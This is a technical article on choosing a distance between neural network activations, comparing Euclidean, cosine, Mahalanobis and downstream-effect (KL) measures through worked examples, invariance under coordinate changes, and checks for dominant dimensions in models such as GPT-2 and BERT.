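# Choosing a distance between neural network activations: Euclidean, cosine, Mahalanobis and downstream effect

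## What it means for two activations to be close

An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input, or for one piece of a text. People who want to explain what a network represents often look for other inputs with similar activations, or check how close a simplified copy of an activation is to the original. Both require a distance, a rule that takes two activations and returns a number that is small when they count as close. The main candidates are Euclidean distance (the length of the straight line between the two vectors), cosine distance (based on the angle between them), Mahalanobis distance (the gap between them relative to the normal spread of activations) and downstream-effect distance (how much the model's output changes when one activation replaces the other). These four can each pick a different nearest neighbor for the same activation,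 so an explanation of the network can depend on which distance is used.

### How a language model produces activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The standard design, the transformer, looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Even the four fairly small models studied in *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) use vectors with between 2,048 and 3,072 coordinates.

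Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

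The running vector is the residual stream, and most studies of activation distance take their activations from it.

Modern transformers also normalize the vector before each block and once more after the last layer. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned weight and shift to each coordinate. Before the weight and shift, the result always has length √n, where n is the number of coordinates, so every vector lies on the same sphere. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Doubling a vector doesn't change the output of either method.

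After the final normalization, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change which of the two is more likely, but a much smaller change in the gap between them can.

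Suppose someone runs the model on a few thousand texts and collects the activations at one layer. Each coordinate has a variance, the average squared distance from its mean, and each pair of coordinates has a covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The covariance matrix Σ holds these numbers, with the variances on its diagonal. It describes the shape of the cloud of activations, which is long in some directions and thin in others. The cloud can be so uneven that a handful of coordinates dominates both Euclidean and cosine distance, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite*.

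### Explanations that depend on closeness

This dependence on the choice of distance is clearest when researchers explain an activation by finding inputs with similar activations. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) collects the inputs whose activations lie within a threshold ε of the activation being studied, then looks for what those inputs have in common. If they are all sentences about John and share nothing else, the activation encodes that the subject is John. The researcher chooses both ε and the distance. *InversionView* uses Euclidean distance divided by the length of the studied activation vector for a small model that counts characters, and cosine distance for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

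Other explanations replace an activation with a simpler approximation and argue that little has been lost because the distance between the two is small. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) compares the relative error of such approximations with the change they cause in the model's output. The two rise together, with rank correlations often above 0.7 in the larger models, but the link is weaker in many intermediate layers. A small error is therefore decent evidence that an approximation has little effect on the output, but far from a guarantee.

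Researchers also measure closeness when they compare directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property such as truthfulness from activations, and its weights form a direction in activation space. Similar directions suggest, but do not prove, that two probes detect the same property. Safety conclusions can depend on this inference. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) relates the similarity of probe directions to how well a probe for one kind of falsehood works on another, and warns that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

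A monitor can compare a new activation with a stock of familiar ones and flag it if it is too far away. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) scores inputs by their nearest neighbors among stored activations and lets the user choose cosine or Mahalanobis distance. According to the paper, cosine distance works well in high dimensions, while Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations and can separate classes better. However, Mahalanobis distance becomes fragile when the covariance matrix is ill-conditioned, which happens when the reference activations barely vary in some directions.

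### Four definitions

Write x and y for two activations with n coordinates each.

Euclidean distance is the length of their difference:

‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Euclidean distance counts a gap of one unit the same in every coordinate, which is an assumption about the network that often goes unexamined. Bouhsine (2026) writes in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that "Every metric is a geometric hypothesis": Euclidean distance presupposes that all axes are equally meaningful and that differences in size matter.

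Cosine distance drops the part about size:

1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product, x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It is undefined if either vector is zero.

Mahalanobis distance brings in the covariance matrix of a reference set:

√((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

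When the coordinates are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by that coordinate's standard deviation and then takes the Euclidean length. When they are correlated, the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ applies the same scaling along the cloud's principal axes. *HOLE* (2025), a method for studying the shape of activation clouds, states as a theorem that Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes the cloud equally wide in every direction. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the measure in 1936, after work on comparing skulls by their measurements, where a difference of a few millimeters means more in a feature that hardly varies.

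This formula applies to points, such as activations, but not to probe directions. A probe acts on activations through a dot product, so if the activations are stretched, the probe's weights must shrink to match for its output to stay the same. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) therefore weights by Σ when comparing probes, whereas the distance between points uses Σ⁻¹.

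Downstream-effect distance leaves the activations behind and compares predictions. Let p be the model's next-token distribution with the original activation x in place, and p′ the distribution after someone swaps in y and runs the remaining layers. The usual comparison is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ p′) = p₁ ln(p₁/p′₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/p′₂) + …

with one term for each token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as p′ gives little probability to tokens that p favors. For small changes to x, a matrix known as the pullback Fisher metric approximates it.

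Euclidean and cosine distance need only the two vectors. Mahalanobis distance also needs a reference set, and its value depends on that set. Downstream effect needs the model and another run through the later layers for every candidate. Cosine distance and downstream effect are not metrics in the strict mathematical sense, because both can be zero for two different activations. KL divergence also generally changes when p and p′ are swapped.

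### When Euclidean and cosine distance agree

Expanding the square of the Euclidean distance gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 (x · y)

Suppose both vectors have the same length r. Then x · y equals r² times the cosine of the angle between them, and the right-hand side becomes 2r² − 2r² cos θ. Dividing by r² leaves

‖x − y‖² / r² = 2 (1 − cos θ) = 2 × cosine distance

For vectors of equal length r, the squared Euclidean distance divided by r² is twice the cosine distance, so both distances rank neighbors identically. Bouhsine proves this for r = 1 and concludes that a nearest-neighbor search on unit vectors returns the same neighbors under either distance.

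For vectors of equal length, cosine and Euclidean distance give the same rankings but different values, so the same threshold has a different effect under each. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in both of the studies mentioned above. For vectors of equal length, a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees and a Euclidean distance of √0.2 times their length, or about 45%. That is more than four times the 10% allowed by the same threshold on the normalized Euclidean distance they use.

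Two distances can also agree on a ranking that isn't meaningful. Bouhsine argues that rescaling vectors to unit length after training does not make the angles between them meaningful if the training objective never constrained those angles.

With unequal lengths, the identity gains a term:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ × cosine distance

The first part measures the difference in length, and the second measures the difference in direction. A change in one can hide a change in the other. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) describe a path on which this happens in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*. A vector turns toward a target of length 1, and its own length is always twice the cosine of the angle between them. When the cosine is 0.1, the vector has length 0.2 and its Euclidean distance to the target is 1. When the cosine reaches 0.4, the length is 0.8 and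 the Euclidean distance is still 1. Cosine distance has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, but a plot of Euclidean distance alone would show no progress.

### One query and four nearest neighbors

A made-up model with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show that the four distances can give different results. The query activation is (10, 1), and the four candidates are A at (13, 1), B at (10, 2.5), C at (20, 2) and D at (14, 5). In the reference set, x₁ has a standard deviation of 5 and x₂ has one of 0.25. The two are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 25 and 0.0625. The model assigns probabilities to two tokens. The first token's logit exceeds the second's by 0.1(x₁ − x₂), so softmax gives the first token a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(x₁ − x₂))). For the query, the logit difference is 0.9 and the probability is 71.1%.

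Candidate C differs from the query by 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, so the Euclidean distance is √(100 + 1) = 10.05. The dot product with the query is 10 × 20 + 1 × 2 = 202, and the product of the two lengths, √101 × √404, is also 202, so the cosine is 1 and the cosine distance is 0. In standard deviations, the differences are 10/5 = 2 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the Mahalanobis distance is √(4 + 16) = 4.47. The logit difference doubles to 1.8, which raises the first token's probability from 71.1% to 85.8%. The KL divergence is then 0.711 ln(0.711/0.858) + 0.289 ln(0.289/0.142), or about 0.072.

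The same steps for the other candidates give this table, with the smallest distance in each column in bold.

| Candidate | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Probability of first token | Downstream effect (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (13, 1) | 3.00 | 0.0003 | **0.60** | 76.9% | 0.0088 |
| B (10, 2.5) | **1.50** | 0.0105 | 6.00 | 67.9% | 0.0024 |
| C (20, 2) | 10.05 | **0** | 4.47 | 85.8% | 0.0720 |
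| D (14, 5) | 5.66 | 0.0295 | 16.02 | 71.1% | **0** |

B is the closest activation to the query in Euclidean distance, which counts every coordinate in the same units. It differs from the query by 1.5 in a single coordinate. But that coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in the reference set, so B is six standard deviations away, which makes it an unusual activation for that set.

C is the query doubled, so it is the closest activation if closeness means having the same mix of coordinates, whatever the overall strength. It ranks last under Euclidean distance and downstream effect.

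If closeness means having the least unusual difference, given how activations usually vary, then A is closest. Its gap of 3 is twice B's, but it lies in a coordinate where deviations of 5 are common.

D is the only candidate that can replace the query without changing the prediction. Both of its coordinates are 4 higher than the query's, so x₁ − x₂ is still 9, much as the difference between the "cup" and "glass" logits stays the same when both rise by the same amount. But D is the farthest of the four from the query by cosine and Mahalanobis distance. A model might never produce such an activation on real text, and measuring the downstream effect would not reveal that.

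The shape of the query's neighborhood, the set of activations within a chosen distance of it, depends on which distance is used. Euclidean distance gives a disc, and cosine distance gives an infinite wedge with its tip at the origin. Mahalanobis distance gives an ellipse that, at distance 1, reaches 5 units along the first coordinate and a quarter of a unit along the second. Downstream effect gives an infinite diagonal strip, which includes the point (1009, 1000) because its coordinates also differ by 9.

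Two of the four measures, Mahalanobis distance and downstream effect, depend on facts outside the vectors. If both coordinates had a standard deviation of 5, Mahalanobis distance would be Euclidean distance divided by 5, and B would be closest to the query. If the logit difference were 0.1x₁, B would also be closest by downstream effect, because it shares the query's first coordinate.

The toy model leaves out normalization, which would change C's place. In a real transformer, the final normalization removes length, so doubling a vector at the last layer would give the same prediction. Doubling it earlier in the network matters. The next block normalizes its input, so its output is unchanged, but that output is added to a vector twice as long and changes its direction less.

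### The same disagreement in trained models

Euclidean and cosine distance also disagree in real models, though less cleanly. Mudarisov and colleagues ran six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1,024 passages each. For every intermediate activation, they counted how many of the 1,023 final activations from other passages were closer to it than its own passage's final activation was. This count often began to fall at earlier layers under cosine distance than under Euclidean distance. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, activations kept moving closer in direction to their passage's final activation while their Euclidean distance from it stayed nearly flat, as can happen on the path the researchers constructed.

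Godoy Ortiz found a sharper conflict between cosine and Mahalanobis distance, using 1,200 sentences in five languages. The sentences express 40 simple properties, such as being hot, some as direct translations of one another and some in free wording. Under cosine distance, after a few dominant directions were removed, sentences about the same property were closest over a range of layers, followed by sentences about related properties and then unrelated ones. Under Mahalanobis distance, direct translations were still the closest pairs, but free rewordings of the same property were farther apart than sentences about different properties. As with A and B in the toy example, this happens because Mahalanobis distance shrinks the high-variance directions along which different concepts differ and stretches the low-variance directions along which wordings of one concept differ. Whether two phrasings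 of one idea count as close therefore depends on which distance the researcher uses.

Neither kind of closeness determines what the model will predict. Mudarisov and colleagues correlated the cosine distance between pairs of final activations with the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. Only normalization, the unembedding and softmax remain after these activations, yet the correlation ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even the higher figure leaves about 60% of the variance in KL divergence unexplained by a linear fit. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) measures cosine distance and KL divergence for the same ambiguous word in two contexts and, as its title indicates, finds similar activations that lead to different predictions.

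## Deciding what is compared and which changes of coordinates should not matter

Before choosing a distance, a researcher must decide what kind of vectors to compare. Activations are points. A perturbation is the difference between two activations, or a vector added to an activation to change the model's behavior (steering). A probe direction is a list of weights that turns an activation into a score. All of these have the same number of coordinates, so software will return a cosine for any pair of them. But a change of coordinates affects each kind differently, and a weighting that suits activations can be the opposite of what probes need.

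### Why probes need the opposite weighting

Suppose we replace every activation h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, so another matrix M⁻¹ undoes it. M might rotate the activations, stretch some coordinates or mix coordinates together. The difference between two activations x and y becomes Mx − My = M(x − y), so perturbations transform in the same way as activations.

A probe with weights w gives the score wᵀh. If a change of coordinates replaces h with Mh, the new weights w′ must satisfy w′ᵀMh = wᵀh for every h to keep the score the same. This gives w′ = M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that probe weights and steering vectors are different types of object, and that converting one into the other requires additional structure. A covariance matrix can provide this structure.

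The covariance matrix of the activations becomes MΣMᵀ. Putting this into the squared Mahalanobis distance gives

(x − y)ᵀMᵀ · M⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹M⁻¹ · M(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y)

Every M cancels. For two probes u and v, the product that cancels uses Σ itself:

(M⁻ᵀu)ᵀ · MΣMᵀ · M⁻ᵀv = uᵀΣv

These cancellations are why we weight activations and perturbations by Σ⁻¹ but probes by Σ. The second expression is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the reference set, and dividing it by √(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv) gives their correlation. This correlation is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity that Ying and colleagues use, and it predicts how well a probe works on new data far better than the ordinary cosine does.

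The weighting matters a lot in the toy model from the previous section, whose coordinates have standard deviations of 5 and 0.25. A probe with weights (0.1, −0.1), which computes the model's logit difference, is perpendicular to one with weights (0.1, 0.1), so their cosine is 0. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the first coordinate accounts for nearly all the variation in both. Someone who used Σ⁻¹ by mistake would get −0.995 and conclude that the probes are nearly opposite.

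Comparing a probe w with a steering vector v requires no covariance. Adding v to an activation changes the probe's score by wᵀv, which is the same in all coordinates, unlike the cosine between w and v.

### Same predictions, different neighbors

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, uses this kind of coordinate change to argue against treating cosine similarity as a property of the network. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, then replacing h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹ gives the same result, since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh. The network computes the same function, but the dot product between two activations x and y changes from xᵀy to xᵀMᵀMy, so their cosine similarity generally changes too.

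In the toy model, let M multiply the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by 4, which whitens the reference set. The query moves from (10, 1) to (2, 4), and the weights on the logit difference change from (0.1, −0.1) to (0.5, −0.025). The logit difference is still 0.9, but the nearest of the four candidates by Euclidean distance changes from B to A.

Cain measured the effect in two small trained networks. In a two-layer network for the Digits dataset of handwritten numerals, multiplying the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusting the classifier to compensate left every prediction the same, but changed the cosines between pairs of activations by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 68% accuracy, the cosines changed by 0.050.

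Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbors by cosine before and after the change, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbors on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.721 for Digits and 0.723 for CIFAR-10. The paper interprets the Digits figure as roughly 28% of neighbors changing, but this is a mistake. Two lists of ten that share s neighbors contain 20 − s different ones between them, so the overlap is s / (20 − s). An overlap of 0.72 means that s is about 8.4. About 16% of the neighbors changed. (The conversion is exact for a single query and approximate for an average.)

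The size of the effect depends on the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, which Cain varied on the CIFAR-10 network. At a condition number of 1, the matrix is a rotation and no cosine changes. At 20, the Jaccard overlap was about 0.63, so roughly 23% of the ten neighbors changed, and the single nearest neighbor changed for 37% of activations. A condition number of 20 isn't extreme, since whitening the Digits activations, whose variances along their principal axes ran from 0.015 to 36.6, takes a matrix with a condition number of about 49.

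Algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same. The experiments show how far neighbors can move when someone picks M by hand, but they don't show that training could as easily have produced the altered network. Cain recommends either using measures that no invertible map affects or fixing the coordinates by a stated rule, such as whitening. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also argues that the ordinary dot product has no special status, and uses an inner product that gives the same length to all the basic features it aims to find.

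In at least one family of models, training doesn't determine the scale of each coordinate. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 changes no prediction, but it does change the cosines between items. One common training penalty depends only on the product of the two sets of vectors, so it doesn't favor any of these rescalings. For a model with as many dimensions as items, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

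If training penalizes each set of vectors separately, only rotations remain free, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. Bouhsine replies that the freedom to rescale disappears if training holds the vectors at unit length, as contrastive methods such as CLIP do. Ordinary language-model training does not constrain the residual stream in this way.

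### Which changes a transformer allows

Cain's proof requires a linear layer directly after the activation, and Cain acknowledges that residual connections and normalization may restrict the choice of M. In a transformer they restrict it a great deal. RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its length, and a rotation Q (here including reflections) doesn't change lengths, so rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating after. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to rotate an entire model without changing its output. It applies Q to the token embeddings and to every block's output, and undoes it with Qᵀ at every block's input. Each block adds its output a to the running vector h, and both need the same Q for the sum to be rotated correctly, Qh + Qa = Q(h + a), so the same Q has to apply at every layer.

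If a matrix stretches some directions more than others, later weights cannot undo its effect once the vectors have been normalized. The whitening matrix M in the toy model changes the query's length from 10.05 to 4.47 and candidate A's from 13.04 to 4.77. If the next block normalizes these vectors and then applies M⁻¹, the query comes out 2.25 times too long and A 2.73 times too long. No fixed change to the later weights corrects both. An extra layer that applies M⁻¹ before each normalization would solve this, but it would change the architecture. Rotations that vary from layer to layer also need an insertion, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the extra matrix that this puts on the residual path.

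LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so for most rotations, rotating before LayerNorm gives a different result from rotating after it. Ashkboos and colleagues first convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighboring weight matrices. The learned weight on each coordinate, called the gain, also has to move into the next matrix. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, the only rotations that still work are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. With LayerNorm, the signs must also flip all together or not at all.

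Numerical tests agree with the theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a 200-million-parameter model with a simplified RMSNorm. The rotations barely changed its loss of about 3.02, while changing the random seed had a much larger effect. Sweeney applied permitted reorderings and sign flips to seven models, and no logit changed by more than about 0.00013. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates is not permitted in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and doing so changed logits by as much as 106.

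In the residual stream, the only changes of coordinates that can be made without changing the network's output are rotations and uniform scaling, which normalization removes. Neither changes cosines or the order of neighbors by Euclidean distance, so Cain's argument doesn't show that these distances are arbitrary there.

It does apply to other parts of the same model. For the normalized vectors that an attention block receives, doubling the gain on one coordinate and halving the matching weights in the next matrices changes the cosines between vectors but not the model's output. This is the same freedom that Steck and colleagues found. Queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine how strongly each token attends to earlier ones, allow even more freedom. Multiplying all queries by M and all keys by M⁻ᵀ preserves every dot product between a query and a key, but not the distances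 among the keys. (Models that normalize queries and keys, or rotate them to encode position, allow less freedom.) Which changes of coordinates matter therefore depends on where in the model a researcher collects the activations.

### Which distance survives which change

Many researchers standardize activations before comparing them, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation. This often reduces the influence of a few large coordinates, but the result depends on the axes. In the toy model, standardized distance puts A at 0.60 from the query and B at 6.00. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 3.54, so standardizing divides them by the same number, and the distances become 0.85 for A and 0.42 for B. The nearest neighbor changes from A to B, although a transformer could compute exactly the same function in either set of coordinates. Mahalanobis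 distance is 0.60 for A and 6.00 for B both before and after the rotation.

The table shows which values stay the same under four changes to the activations, assuming the researcher recomputes standard deviations and covariances in the new coordinates and adjusts the probes and later layers to compensate for the change.

| Measure | Rotation | Separate rescaling of each coordinate | Any invertible matrix | Adding one fixed vector to all activations |
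|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Cosine distance | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Euclidean distance after standardizing | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Downstream effect | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine between probes | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Mahalanobis cosine between probes | Same | Same | Same | Same |

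The change of coordinates doesn't affect downstream effect, which compares the model's predictions. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, prefers it for this reason, and also finds that distances between outputs are more similar across models than distances between activations. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that multiplying activations by an invertible matrix also doesn't change the lowest loss a linear probe can reach, because the probe's weights can compensate.

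The entries for Mahalanobis distance hold only for the exact inverse covariance. Researchers often add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to make the inversion stable. That constant treats all directions of the current coordinates alike, so rotations still leave the distance unchanged, but some other invertible matrices now change it. Picozzi found the same problem with the pullback Fisher metric. Steering directions computed from a stabilized version of the metric matched almost perfectly across coordinate systems when the stabilizing term changed along with the coordinates, and differed substantially when it didn't.

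### Training does not pick coordinates at random

Mahalanobis distance is unchanged by every transformation in the table, but Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that invariance to every invertible matrix is a defect. They were comparing whole networks, and proved that any similarity score with this invariance gives the same result for all sets of activations with at least as many coordinates as examples, provided that the examples are linearly independent. Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem. With 1,000 linearly independent reference activations in 4,096 dimensions, Σ has no inverse. If a researcher uses the standard substitute, the pseudoinverse, every pair of reference activations is exactly the same distance apart, about 44.7.

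Their other objection is that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes training. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and therefore similar Euclidean distances between examples. Their own score, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), stays the same under rotations and uniform scaling but not under other invertible matrices. Cain presents CKA as a way to reduce dependence on coordinates, but it does so only for rotations and uniform scaling.

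Training also favors particular axes, even where the architecture doesn't. If the axes of the residual stream had no special role, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of tail heaviness) of 3. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in their trained model because a few coordinates were very large. After a random rotation, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and suspected Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients.

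Later experiments support this. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the kurtosis exceeded a normal distribution's value of 3 by more than 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, the excess stayed near 0, but the model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that running Adam in rotated coordinates brings the kurtosis close to 3 with no loss of performance. The large coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of Adam that the model does not need.

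With Adam, the choice of axes also affects what a model learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on identical data. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start, but their query and key weights differed by a rotation. They continued to compute the same function under gradient descent, up to rounding error, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

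All this answers part of Cain's argument. A trained network's coordinates are not chosen arbitrarily from all the equivalent ones, so distances in them can be reproducible and can reflect how the network learned. But reproducible distances need not reflect what the network computes, and some of the structure comes from the optimizer. Conclusions that hold for every equivalent version of a model require a distance that stays the same under every change of coordinates the architecture allows. In the residual stream, Euclidean and cosine distance meet this requirement and standardized distance does not, while for normalized activations all three can fail.

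A distance that passes the test can still be dominated by one coordinate. Rotating a model spreads an unusually large coordinate across all the axes and lowers the kurtosis to 3, but it leaves every cosine unchanged. If one coordinate dominated the cosines before the rotation, the direction it was rotated to dominates them afterward.

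## Checking whether a few dimensions dominate Euclidean and cosine distance

A single coordinate can account for almost all of the cosine similarity between two language model activations, even though each activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. You can check for this with a few thousand activations from the layer you are studying and three measurements: the average cosine between random pairs, each coordinate's share of that average, and the correlation between distances before and after removing the largest coordinates. The average cosine is the best known of these, but it can be high when there is little problem and zero when one coordinate dominates.

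### The three measurements

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used the average cosine between activations to measure anisotropy in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Each estimate came from 1,000 randomly sampled words in one layer. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

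A cosine is hard to interpret without this baseline, the average cosine between activations of random words. If the activations of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but those of random words average 0.99, the word's activations are unusually far apart despite their high cosine. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from every average. This makes layers comparable, but it can't change which activations are nearest neighbors, because it lowers every cosine in a layer by the same amount.

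The mean-norm ratio in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) is a quicker check that doesn't require comparing pairs of activations. It divides the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations. If all activations have the same length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.81.

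To find out where a high average comes from, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term for each coordinate:

cos(x, y) = x₁y₁ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) + … + xₙyₙ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Averaging a coordinate's term in the cosine over many random pairs, then dividing by the average cosine, gives that coordinate's share. In the toy model, the first coordinate contributes 0.937 to the cosine between the query (10, 1) and candidate D (14, 5), and the second contributes 0.033, so the first supplies about 97% of the total. If all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 contributed equally, each would supply 0.13%.

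The last measurement tests whether the dominant coordinates also determine which pairs look similar. It involves recomputing the cosines for the same pairs without the top one, three or five coordinates, then correlating them with the original cosines. The squared correlation, r², is the fraction of the variance in the original cosines that a linear fit to the new ones explains. An r² near 1 means that the relative similarities of the pairs barely change when those coordinates are removed, while an r² near 0 means that the removed coordinates mostly determined them.

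### A large mean and a large variance do different harm

Let x and y be two random activations from a reference set in which coordinate i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Then

average of xᵢyᵢ = μᵢ²

average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² = 2σᵢ²

A large mean therefore raises the dot product and the average cosine, but it cancels out of Euclidean distance, so a coordinate's share of the average squared Euclidean distance equals its share of the total variance. In the toy model, the standard deviations are 5 and 0.25, so the first coordinate contributes 99.75% of the average squared distance.

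If a coordinate is large but nearly constant, it pushes every cosine toward 1. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that the differences between cosines then still come from the rest of the space. This is true, but those differences no longer measure angles in the rest of the space. If the constant coordinate has a large value m, and r and s are the remaining parts of two activations, then

cos(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖r − s‖² / (2m²)

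so cosine ranks neighbors by the Euclidean distance between the remaining parts. Take (1, 0) as a query, with (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) as candidates. By cosine, (3, 0) is nearer, since it points the same way. After adding a third coordinate of 100 to all three, the cosine distances are 0.0002 for (3, 0) and 0.00002 for the other candidate, which is now nearer. Subtracting the average activation undoes the damage.

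A coordinate with a large variance and a mean of zero can dominate cosine without raising the average cosine between tokens. Suppose one coordinate out of 768 is 100 for half the tokens and −100 for the other half, while the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two tokens with the same sign in that coordinate have a cosine of about 0.93, and two with opposite signs about −0.93. The average is 0, as it would be if activations were spread evenly in all directions, but cosine mostly reflects the sign of one coordinate. Subtracting the average activation doesn't change this, because the average is already zero.

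The average cosine misses this case completely, which supports the view of Rudman, Gillman and colleagues in *IsoScore* that it is not an appropriate measure of isotropy. Each coordinate's share of the average cosine also misses this case, so it is safer to run the dropping test twice, once dropping the coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine and once dropping those with the highest variance.

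Both versions can miss a dominant direction that doesn't line up with a single coordinate. Repeating the test with principal directions instead of coordinates detects these cases.

### What the 2021 measurements found

Timkey and van Schijndel applied the test to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four transformers with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through each model in passages of 128 tokens and sampled 500,000 pairs. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector of 300 coordinates.

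| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | r² after dropping one | r² after dropping three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
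| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

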